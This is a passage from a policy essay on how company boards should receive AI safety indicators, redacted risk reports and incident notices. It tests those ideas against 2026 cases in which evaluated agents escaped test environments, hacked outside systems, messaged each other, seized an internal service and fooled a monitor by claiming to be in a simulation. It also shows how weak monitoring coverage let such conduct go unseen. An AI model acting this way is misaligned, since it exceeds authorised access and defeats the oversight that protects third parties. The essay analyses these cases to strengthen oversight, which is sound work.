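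| Oldest open near-miss investigation | 45 days | 30 days | 21, 28, 26 | 12 near misses: monitors found 10, staff reported 2. Last quarter 7 and 6 |
| Most overdue serious safeguard repair | 60 days | 30 days | 12, 19, 24 | Managers extended three other deadlines |
| Longest wait for an evaluation | 30 days | 21 days | 14, 18, 20 | Two models finished training in the same week |
| Planned tests skipped or shortened | 10% | 5% | 0%, 3%, 4% | 2 of 50. One test was broken |
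| Approved safety posts filled | 80% | 85% | 93%, 90%, 86% | Training budget rose 40%. Number of approved posts unchanged |

The trigger for the hacking score allows for a rise of up to 8 points between monthly tests.

Page two deals with the breach, the decision and the three kinds of report.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Breach | In September agents took 50 million actions inside the company, and monitors checked 46 million of them |
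| Cause | On September 5 research staff moved some agents to a new group of computers without connecting the monitor. Those agents took 3 million actions |
| Action so far | Security staff found the gap on October 2 in their monthly check. They told the committee's chair that day and cut the agents off from the internet and model weights |
| Decision | Managers ask to keep the agents running there, with reduced access, until monitoring starts on November 15. Stopping them would delay the next training run by three weeks |
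| Disagreement | The head of security wants the agents stopped, because nobody has checked what they did in September |
| Training runs | One run planned for October 26, at three times the last run's computing power. Forecast hacking score 70, range 64 to 76 |
| Evaluations | Score of 59 at 100 attempts per task, and still rising with more attempts. Outside testers agree with the score |
| Deployments | Two public releases and one wider internal use. One exception open, for twelve security firms, until December 1 |
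| Changed definitions | None |

The managers' request has some merit, because they have reduced the agents' access and a three-week delay is expensive. But the head of security has the better argument. 3 million of the agents' actions went unmonitored, and reducing their access now does not reveal whether one of them did something harmful in September.

The board has a third option. The company could run the stored records of those actions through its existing monitor, much as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face activity. That might take days instead of weeks. Directors could order the agents stopped until the check is done, then allow the exception if it finds nothing serious. The check works only if the agents could not alter their own records, which is why OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing such records in a form nobody can edit.

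The directors should also make the exception shorter than the month managers requested. If a board accepts whatever deadline managers propose, monitoring will always take that long.

### What directors should ask

Directors could ask at least six other questions about these two pages, none of which requires technical training.

| Question | Answer that should worry them |
|---|---|
| Why did it take 27 days to find the unmonitored agents? | "We compare the records monthly", with no plan to do it weekly |
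| How sure are you that safeguards stop 97% of attackers? | "The test result was 97%" |
| Why did staff report two near misses, down from six? | "Things are getting better", with no evidence from the staff |
| What will you do if the next model scores 76? | "We don't expect that" |
| Why are there no new safety posts when the training budget is up 40%? | "Nobody asked for any" |
| Which indicator do you trust least? | "We trust all of them" |

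In the test, 15 of 500 attackers (3%) got through, but with a sample of that size the true share could plausibly be almost 5%. The limit on the hacking score would then be about 60 instead of 66. The current model scores 59, so a director who reads only the first row sees a margin of 7 points when the real margin could be 1 point.

The fifth question combines two facts that managers often report separately. The filled-posts figure can stay high for years while the number of approved posts falls behind the workload. In the example, the company also has a short-staffed night team, a growing wait for evaluations and a lengthening repair delay, which may all come from the same shortage. A board that looks only for breaches would discuss none of these three problems, because none is past its limit.

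### What the reports cost

Reports take directors' time as well as managers'. If the invented company writes four training reports, twelve evaluation reports and ten deployment reports a year, at two pages each, its safety committee has a manageable 52 pages to read. The larger danger is false alarms. If each of ten indicators has a 5% chance of passing its trigger by chance in any month, the committee's chair will receive about six unnecessary notices a year. With 40 indicators there would be 24, and the chair would probably start to skim them. Boeing's directors had far more than ten safety figures before the door plug blew off. A board should therefore drop an old indicator whenever it adds a new one, unless managers can explain why it needs both.

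False comfort is harder to prevent. Nine of the ten indicators in the example are within their limits, and a busy director could take that to mean the company is 90% safe. The table omits biological weapons, for instance, so one line on page two should name the most serious danger the indicators do not cover. Managers may also use the report to deflect blame after an accident, by pointing out that the board saw the figures and did not object. Asking the board for an explicit decision on each breach makes that excuse harder for both sides to use, because the minutes will record what the directors chose.

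The main drawback is probably the time the reports take from safety staff. If a training report takes 40 hours, an evaluation report 15, a deployment report 20 and a quarterly report 60, the numbers above give a total of 780 hours a year. Thirty notices at two hours each raise that to 840, a little over two-fifths of a full-time job. These are guesses, but even twice that total would be less than half of the 3,776 hours that the OCC estimated for each bank under its standards.

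However, an evaluator who spends two days on a report loses two days of testing for dangerous abilities, and the head of evaluations would be writing to directors in the same week that the team is trying to finish its tests. Companies can reduce this burden by reusing what they already write. OpenAI's safety cases could fill most of a training report. Campos and colleagues recommend a risk register, a continuously updated record of each risk with its owner, indicators, state of safeguards and plan of action, and software could copy most of page one from it.

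If time is still short, managers should first stop writing comments on indicators that are well within their limits. They should keep the event notices, which take little time to write and are the only part of the system that reaches directors before the next meeting.

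## Informing directors without giving them sensitive material

The invented company's two-page report contained nothing that would help anyone steal a model or build a weapon, but it gave directors enough information to decide what to do about the unmonitored agents. The underlying material matters mainly when a director doubts the report, and then someone has to read that material on the board's behalf.

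### Four difficult entries

Suppose the same company has four sensitive matters to report. Its directors might see this:

| | Biological-weapons evaluation | Weakness in a safeguard | Training method | Security breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Model scored 52 on a test of laboratory problem-solving | One way of wording requests got past the biology filter in 6 of 200 tries | After a change in training, the monitor caught 455 of 500 staged violations, down from 490 | An intruder used a contractor's account for nine days and copied internal documents |
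| Margin | 8 points below the limit of 60, but past the trigger of 50 | 3%, against a limit of 1% | 91%, against a minimum of 95% | Intruder passed one of the three barriers around the model weights |
| Confidence | Fairly high. Ten times as many attempts added only 1 point | High that the limit is passed. The true rate is probably between 1% and 6% | High that the monitor got worse, low about why | Medium. Access logs are missing for one of the nine days |
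| Consequence | Filter stays on for all customers. Tests every two weeks instead of monthly | Repair due in ten days. Until then, no biology questions from new customers | Managers ask to continue the run for two weeks while staff find the cause | Managers ask to go ahead with next week's release |
| Left out | Test questions, the model's answers, names of pathogens | The wording, and why the filter misses it | The method, the data, the computing power | The contractor's name, the way in, the software involved |

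The third entry shows how little a director needs to know about a training method. Managers want to keep training a model that they can no longer monitor as well as they promised, and the board can refuse regardless of the method. In the fourth entry, a director could ask why the release can't wait until someone accounts for the missing day.

The last row should be specific. "Some details omitted" would be useless, while "the way in" tells directors what to ask for.

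Anthropic has described real problems in much this way. Its August 2026 Risk Report disclosed an eleven-month gap in coverage by one of its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post. The gap led the company to revise an earlier risk rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the number of conversations in its title. Neither the length of the gap nor the number of chats would show an attacker how to get past a filter. Webull reports that Anthropic also disclosed a training-data bug that taught its Mythos 5 model some bad behaviors it was only supposed to learn to flag. A reader can understand this problem without learning how Anthropic trains its models.

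Reporting a result against a threshold works only if the threshold doesn't change. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and since May 2026 it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web notes that, by Anthropic's account, its models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said the new threshold tracks the danger better, which may be right, and its policy requires the board to approve such changes. But a "below threshold" entry in a report would look the same before and after the change. For a year or so after a change, the report should give the result under both definitions.

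### Questions the entries cannot answer

Directors can't answer some questions without the sensitive material. They can't tell from a score of 52 whether the test covers the steps that stop amateurs from making a weapon, or from the entry on the filter whether the same wording would get past the company's other filters. They would need to know what the new training method does to judge whether the monitor's decline is a passing fault or a permanent effect of the method. They would also need to know how the intruder got in to judge whether the intruder could come back.

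Most directors could not answer these questions even if they had the documents. A retired banker who read the biology transcripts would learn some dangerous facts and still not know whether the test was sound. So for these questions, the board needs someone qualified to read the documents more than it needs access for every director.

### Who reads what

In 2024 Anthropic planned several clearance levels to control which employees could see sensitive material, including training techniques. A board could do the same, as in this example for the biological test:

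| Reader | What they see | How |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | The entry in the first table | Ordinary board papers |
| Two or three directors on the safety committee | Scores for each stage of making a weapon, the kind of help the model gave, and the testers' objections | On paper, in a room at the company, with no phones and no copies |
| A reviewer whom the board chooses | Test questions, the model's answers and the logs | On the company's own computers |

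Nobody listed in the table gets a copy of the model weights. A reviewer who wants to test the model can run it on the company's machines.

The secure room has a precedent in the defense industry. American contractors under foreign ownership often have to set up a board committee of directors with security clearances to oversee how the company protects classified information. The other directors have to take the committee's word, so its members should report a conclusion on each matter they read about ("we would stop this run") and record any disagreement.

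The reviewer should tell the board whether the summary is fair. A useful test is whether a director who had read all the evidence would be likely to decide differently. The reviewer should also list anything left out that directors could safely have seen. Anthropic has tried using its own model, Claude, for part of this job, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of one risk assessment. Such a review is cheap and may catch errors, but it is as circular as having language models estimate AI risk, so a board shouldn't count it as an independent opinion.

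### How Anthropic redacts its Risk Reports

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), at least 200 employees receive each final Risk Report unredacted. Other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions, and the public gets one with more. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the full report to all regular-clearance staff. It narrowed access because the company was growing and some material was too sensitive to share so widely. Two hundred readers are still a useful check on managers, because many of them will know if the public version is misleading.

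Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer send directors "the underlying Risk Report". This seems to mean the full version, and Anthropic could easily make that explicit.

Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version and tries to give a brief reason. The policy lists four reasons for redacting (legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy) and allows others.

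Outside reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic consults the board when it picks them, and the Trust must approve the choice. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. They assess the risk assessment itself and how much Anthropic redacted, whether its stated reasons are sound, whether it fairly weighed those reasons against the public's interest in knowing, and whether any redaction is relevant to their disagreements with the report.

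Such a review is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report is heavily redacted. The board, the Trust, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer can each declare a report heavily redacted, meaning that an outside reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written about an earlier version of the policy, calls that "a very high bar".

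The bar may now be close. Crossing it can mean that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

### The reviews published so far

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports several times, though the policy did not require it. The Trust had not asked for a review of the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about it, and he thought the Trust should at least ask for one next time.

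The early redactions seem to have been harmless. In October 2025, METR found that the redactions in a pilot report on sabotage were justified on balance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, examined five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. It found that revealing any of the passages would have some downside for Anthropic and add little to the public's understanding, although Anthropic could have published part of one. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe caused by the model's sabotage was very low but not negligible.

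In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But the review considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which Anthropic did not believe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published the same day, after Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

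METR could still publish its main conclusions. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. But as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

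Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, its current Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would make the risks worse. That is a reasonable case for keeping the details from the public but a poor one for keeping them from Anthropic's directors. The policy doesn't promise directors an unredacted copy of an outside review.

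The reviews also came late. Anthropic published its Risk Report on August 14. METR's review of one section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came 67 days later and was based only on the internal report. The review of the section on automated research took 83 days. By then it described models as they had been almost four months earlier, so a board that waited for it would have been making decisions based on old models.

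Until at least October, Anthropic could also veto METR's reviews. The published reviews report very little interference, but outsiders could not know about a review that Anthropic had stopped. METR had more freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which confidential evidence it could publish but had no editorial control, according to METR's summary. Directors at each company could ask for its private report.

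### What a summary loses

The clearest example of a misleading summary involved no redactions. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

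METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey behind that sentence. Five of the 16 employees surveyed at first gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so 15 people who each thought there was a 40% chance would have produced the same result. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule the danger out.

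METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and the model's record since release. It called the report's evidence inadequate and expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer. METR found out how the question was worded because it had the questionnaire, but a director who read "none of 16" would have had no reason to ask.

Private information can also make a reviewer less worried. In the March review, METR dropped or downgraded several objections after Anthropic answered its questions privately. In one answer, Anthropic said that a test of the model's ability to do suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. This slightly reassured METR about the model, but made it more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

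So counting redactions is a poor measure of openness. METR had no redactions to judge in the February report, which nevertheless relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. Whoever writes the summary decides what counts as evidence, and even an honest author will tend to leave out what seems unimportant to them. (Deliberate distortion is a separate problem.)

### When security is a pretext

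Managers can avoid sharing awkward information by calling it sensitive, and a director without access can't easily tell whether they are right. Most of Anthropic's reasons for withholding material from the public apply weakly to directors. Intellectual property is rarely a good reason, except for a director with a stake in a competitor, because directors owe the company loyalty and already see its secret budgets and merger plans. Privacy justifies removing names. Legal restrictions can be real, for example when export rules cover a director who is a foreign citizen. Public safety is the strongest reason, but it justifies withholding only the hazardous details, such as a recipe or a way past a filter.

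For each omission, the board report should give a reason that applies to directors, and someone other than the author should check that reason. The stated reason can be wrong even when withholding the material is justified. METR found that one passage Anthropic had withheld as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive.

### A right to ask for more

Delaware law already lets a director inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job, and a court can enforce this. Lawsuits are too slow for a decision about a training run, though, and a court may attach conditions. A board could write a faster rule for itself:

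- Any director may name an entry and ask to see the evidence behind it.
- Within five working days, the safety committee or the reviewer reads that evidence and reports back.
- Managers may decide where and how the evidence is read, but not whether.
- If managers think even the reviewer should not see something, they explain why in writing, and the directors who are not managers decide.
- Each quarterly report lists the requests and any refusals.

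Under this rule, a director who suspects a pretext doesn't have to prove it. The rule also protects secrets fairly well, since the reviewer would settle most requests and no director would take the material home. A director could abuse it by asking about everything, so the board might limit each director to a few requests a quarter.

However, directors can only ask about entries that look odd, and "none of 16" did not look odd. The reviewer should also check some entries at random. If one entry in ten is misleading, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one misleading entry (1 − 0.9²⁰). If managers choose the 20, the results can't be generalized to the other entries.

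Sampling would also suit reviewers who cannot read everything. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is right that six people will miss things, but they can find out whether the summaries are generally honest by checking a sample of the documents.

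The board still has to trust its reviewer. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models and needs their permission for access. A board can make its reviewer less dependent on managers by choosing the reviewer itself and requiring the board's consent before managers end the reviewer's access.

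## Testing the indicators against the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into real computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Both companies have published enough detail to check roughly whether regular indicators would have warned their directors in time.

### Three cases and their dates

In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the test environment, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 and went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According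 to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on July 19 about its own systems led staff to discover a day later that its models were responsible.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its test records from July 23. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the systems of three organizations during hacking exercises that an outside partner, Irregular, had built. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on.

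OpenAI reviewed its records too and found that on June 18 an agent researching public medical spending had entered the system behind an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to August 11.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents | Medicare portal |
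|---|---|---|---|
| Event | July 11 | April (the earliest) | June 18 |
| Company discovered its role | July 20 | July 24 | August 11 |
| Company began telling those affected | July 20 | July 27 | September 10 |
| Public learned who was responsible | July 21 | July 30 | September 24 |
| Event to discovery | 9 days | 85 to 114 days | 54 days |
| Discovery to telling those affected | Same day | 3 days | 30 days |
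| Telling those affected to public disclosure | 1 day | 3 days | 14 days |
| Event to public disclosure | 10 days | 91 to 120 days | 98 days |

Anthropic's figures are ranges because it gave only the month of the earliest incidents. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. That incident had gone unnoticed for six to eight months.

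Discovery was the longest step in all three cases, so faster escalation would have removed only part of the delay. The exception is the month OpenAI took to notify Australia, which the company attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI's staff noticed trouble three times before the attack on Hugging Face. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for each other. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They shut the service down and rebuilt it. Hacking tests resumed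 on July 7, and agents were back on the internet within a day.

These events came 46, 14 and 6 days before the break-in began. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

A count of near misses would have included all three events, but directors would have seen it too late in a quarterly report. On the invented company's schedule, they would have discussed the April to June figures on July 14, the day after the break-in ended. An immediate notice would have worked better. If the team that saw agents on the internet in May had been required to tell the chair of the safety committee within four hours, the chair would have had more than six weeks to ask questions.

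Several of the proposed indicators would have shown no problem throughout. Staff investigated the June alert and found its source, so a measure of how quickly they review alerts would probably have looked normal. They repaired the service within about a day of the July alert, so no investigation or repair would have been overdue. The share of attackers that safeguards stop would not have helped, because OpenAI had switched off its customer safeguards for these tests. OpenAI later found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions. A director who saw only figures from customer products would have been reassured about a risk that came from OpenAI's own tests.

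The missing figure is the number of near misses that involve the same system or the same kind of behavior. By July 5, OpenAI had had three such events in six weeks, all connected with the same software service. The agents' takeover of the German wiki in the spring should also have been counted. Unnamed employees told Fortune (2026) that executives had pressed staff to keep quiet about it, though OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

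### The figures nobody had

Anthropic has described no comparable warnings in the environments where its models went wrong. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, asked the company whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before July 23 and whether anyone was responsible for reviewing network logs. He wrote that its reply addressed neither question. If nobody was looking for such activity, a count of near misses would have been zero whether or not any had occurred.

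Coverage is the indicator that would have exposed this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It kept the transcripts, so it could have calculated what share it had reviewed. Directors who saw a low figure in the spring would have known that Anthropic had little way of detecting a break-in, though not that one had happened.

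Reviewing a random sample of transcripts was unlikely to be enough to find the unauthorized access. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, and six of them involved unauthorized access. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. The reviewer would also have had to recognize the unauthorized access in the transcript.

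OpenAI had a similar gap. It had aimed its monitoring of models' written reasoning mainly at employees' coding agents and less at research and testing. A coverage figure that included research agents would have directed attention to the right part of the company before both the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents. OpenAI had the activity records, since it later searched them, but it has not published what share of the activity it was monitoring at the time.

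| Precursor | Indicator that would have shown it | Was anyone collecting the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on the internet in May, and control of an internal service by July | Near misses, grouped by system | Staff had separate records, and OpenAI has described no combined count |
| Little monitoring of agents in research and tests (both companies) | Monitored agent activity | The records existed, but neither company has published a share |
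| Internet access left on in Anthropic's tests | Share of test environments that staff checked before use | Apparently not. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew of the error |
| Hacking tasks that may have had no solution (OpenAI) | Share of test tasks that no model has solved | Test logs held the results, and OpenAI analyzed them afterwards |

The table's third indicator was not among the seven proposed earlier and should be added. To track it, someone only has to confirm that each environment is sealed and record the date. A company can report it without revealing anything about how the environments work.

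Even full monitoring coverage would have missed some dangerous behavior. Anthropic ran its monitor for dangerous agent behavior on the old transcripts. The monitor flagged about half of one model's actions during its attack, but only about 1% of the actions of Claude Mythos 5, the model whose conduct worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had repeatedly said it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. The staged tests that accompany a coverage figure should therefore include agents that offer plausible excuses.

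Anthropic's pre-release tests of model behavior also gave no warning of misconduct this serious. In February, in its last scheduled report to its directors, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as very low. It raised the rating to low in August, according to The Next Web. The January incident happened before Anthropic wrote the February report, and it involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a model the report assessed. A rating of low may still be right, since none of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. But the directors could not see how little evidence about the tests supported the earlier rating.

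### What looks obvious only afterwards

Everyone who wrote about these incidents knew how they ended and looked back for warning signs, as investigators did at Texas City. OpenAI's timeline starts on April 20, when an agent first wrote a stray file to the software service. Nobody would or should have reported that to a director. OpenAI learned only in later reviews that agents had probed their surroundings more and more as training went on. It conceded that it had become better at finding such behavior because it knew what to look for.

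The share of unsolved tasks is a similar case. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Despite this apparent link, the indicator would raise an alarm over almost every hard test, because a good test is supposed to contain tasks that current models can't do. It becomes useful only if staff check whether each unsolved task has a solution at all.

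Anthropic has provided the best evidence on false alarms. After finding the fourth incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and the first pass flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. A second pass, in which Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, so the raw count of flags would have been useless to a board. At one minute per transcript, human reviewers would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to do the second pass.

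Filtering alarms creates a risk that staff will dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed real faults in its training environments as false positives, and OpenAI's on-call staff let the June test continue. Internal auditors could reopen 20 randomly chosen dismissed alerts each quarter and report how many were wrongly closed. These audits would have checked the judgments that failed at both companies.

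Judging an event can be difficult even with full information. Australian officials first worried that OpenAI's agents had also entered three other government websites. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, then said that the activity there appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Information Age's later *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three before it turned to Medicare. The failed attempt was a near miss, but an official looking for damage would call it normal because it caused none.

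OpenAI has not published how many comparable alerts led nowhere, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often a four-hour notice would have wasted the chair's time. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehavior across the major AI companies, most of which did not end in a break-in. Directors could tolerate dozens of half-page notices a year, spread over several companies. Stopping a training run dozens of times would be far more burdensome, so a board can reasonably set a lower bar for hearing about an event than for halting work.

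The outside check on OpenAI's account was also narrow. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, concentrated on July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI defined as in scope (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The evidence for the May and June warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own investigation.

### What the boards heard

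Neither company has said when its directors learned of any of these incidents. OpenAI wrote that once its response teams understood the scale of the Hugging Face attack, they reported regularly to executives. It did not say when it told its Safety and Security Committee about the attack, or whether the committee had heard about the events of May, June or early July. The directors are unlikely to have known more than the response leaders, who had themselves missed the significance of the messages.

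Anthropic's public accounts don't mention its board. Casar had asked for the company's rules on when staff must tell its leaders about an incident, and he listed this among the questions it had not fully answered. Anthropic promises to notify directors promptly only of material breaches of its own policy, and a misconfigured test in a partner's environment might not count as one.

The Medicare case shows why the date matters. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12 and emailed the Australian agency four weeks later. If the committee's chair had received a notice in August, the obvious question would have been whether anyone had told the agency. OpenAI may have told its directors then, but if so, either nobody asked or the answer didn't lead the company to notify the agency sooner.

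Outsiders know much more about how the warning moved through the Australian government, because a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and texts in November. OpenAI had sent it to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Security staff opened the message about 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. That was also slow, but outsiders can see from the dates where the message was delayed. A board could ask its own company for the same kind of record after any serious incident.

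### The pauses and the new rules

Both companies stopped work on a scale that would have been hard to imagine a year earlier.

| Company | Start | What stopped | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 20 | The hacking test, then by July 25 all training and use of the internal model behind most of the attack | Case by case, under new restrictions |
| Anthropic | July 23 | All hacking evaluations | Resumed by August 31 |
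| Anthropic | After the July incidents | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models, for several weeks | Mostly resumed by August 31 |
| OpenAI | August | Some training, for two weeks | After the two weeks |
| OpenAI | September | Training of its most capable models, for 11 days | October 1 |

Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause. Every pause in the table followed an incident rather than an indicator passing a limit.

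Anthropic had come closer to acting on a leading indicator in April. It was creating training environments faster than staff could check them, so it froze changes to them for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of its environments for faults and put them back only after repairs. Anthropic thinks this work may have prevented worse incidents, which is plausible but impossible to confirm. It also admits that its security drive that spring overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. BP's reforms had similarly left out drilling.

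The new rules address many of the precursors. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, to check that every challenge has a solution, and to monitor runs as they happen. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a worrying signal, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On June 27, that rule would have put the burden of proof on whoever wanted the test to continue.

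The commitments to tell outsiders are looser. OpenAI's September framework for reporting misaligned behavior puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", with a first public notice "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The framework appeared six days after OpenAI's email to Australia, but none of the first reports under it covered the Medicare breach. There are good reasons to give a victim time to fix a weakness before the public hears of it, but they don't apply to directors, who can keep the information confidential. The published rules of both companies still set no deadline for telling directors about an incident of this kind.

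## How managers distort the risk figures a board sees, and how boards can check them

In the incidents of 2026, staff mostly missed the warnings or misjudged them. Managers can also understand a bad figure and change it before directors see it. They seldom need to lie, because a risk figure depends on a model, assumptions, what staff count and when they measure, and managers can usually find a respectable reason to alter any of these. Three American banks and England's public health service provide well-documented cases.

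### A new model at JPMorgan

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. According to a March 2013 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the office's trading pushed its value at risk to $132 million in January 2012, above its limit of $95 million. Value at risk is an estimate of the most the office should lose on 95 days out of 100. At the end of that month the office started using a new model, and the figure halved to $66 million although the holdings were much the same.

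The traders then had room to increase their positions. The face value of the portfolio that had caused the breach roughly tripled by the end of March, from $51 billion to $157 billion, and the bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion on it. In May JPMorgan went back to the old model, which raised the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from the reported $67 million to $129 million.

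JPMorgan had some grounds for a new model, because staff believed the old one overstated the risk. But the bank's own review found that the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which halved an estimate of how much prices move. The error may well have been honest, but people who expect a lower figure and get one have little reason to look for a mistake.

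### A new assumption at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, collapsed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers, its directors and the Federal Reserve's own supervisors.

The bank had exceeded its limit on this risk on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review. In April 2022 managers dealt with the breach by changing their assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank. The Federal Reserve called the new assumption "counterintuitive". Over the same period they removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates.

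A hypothetical bank shows how much the reported loss can depend on the assumption about how long depositors stay. The bank has $100 billion of bonds, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of capital. If rates rise by one percentage point, the bonds lose 5% of their value, or $5 billion. The deposits offset part of this loss, because the bank can keep paying its old, low rate for as long as depositors stay. If they stay for two years on average, this is worth about 2% of the deposits, or $1.8 billion, so the bank loses $3.2 billion, or 32% of its capital. If managers assume four years, the offset doubles to $3.6 billion and the loss falls to 14% of capital. With a limit of 20%, the longer assumption removes the breach without any change in the bank's bonds or deposits.

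A bank can only estimate how long depositors will stay, and it should revise the estimate when it learns more, so managers can easily abuse the assumption to make risk look lower. Silicon Valley Bank changed its assumption in a way that lowered its measured risk. It also failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and it changed the assumptions in those tests to lower the measured risk. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew over $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*.

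Silicon Valley Bank's directors had set the limits themselves, and they had about five years of breaches to discuss before anyone changed the assumption. After that long, the board was not about to act, and the change removed its last reminder of the problem.

### A partial count at Wells Fargo

Managers at Wells Fargo set branch staff very high sales targets, so staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for this kind of conduct. A rising number of dismissals would have been a useful warning to the board, but the directors did not get the full count.

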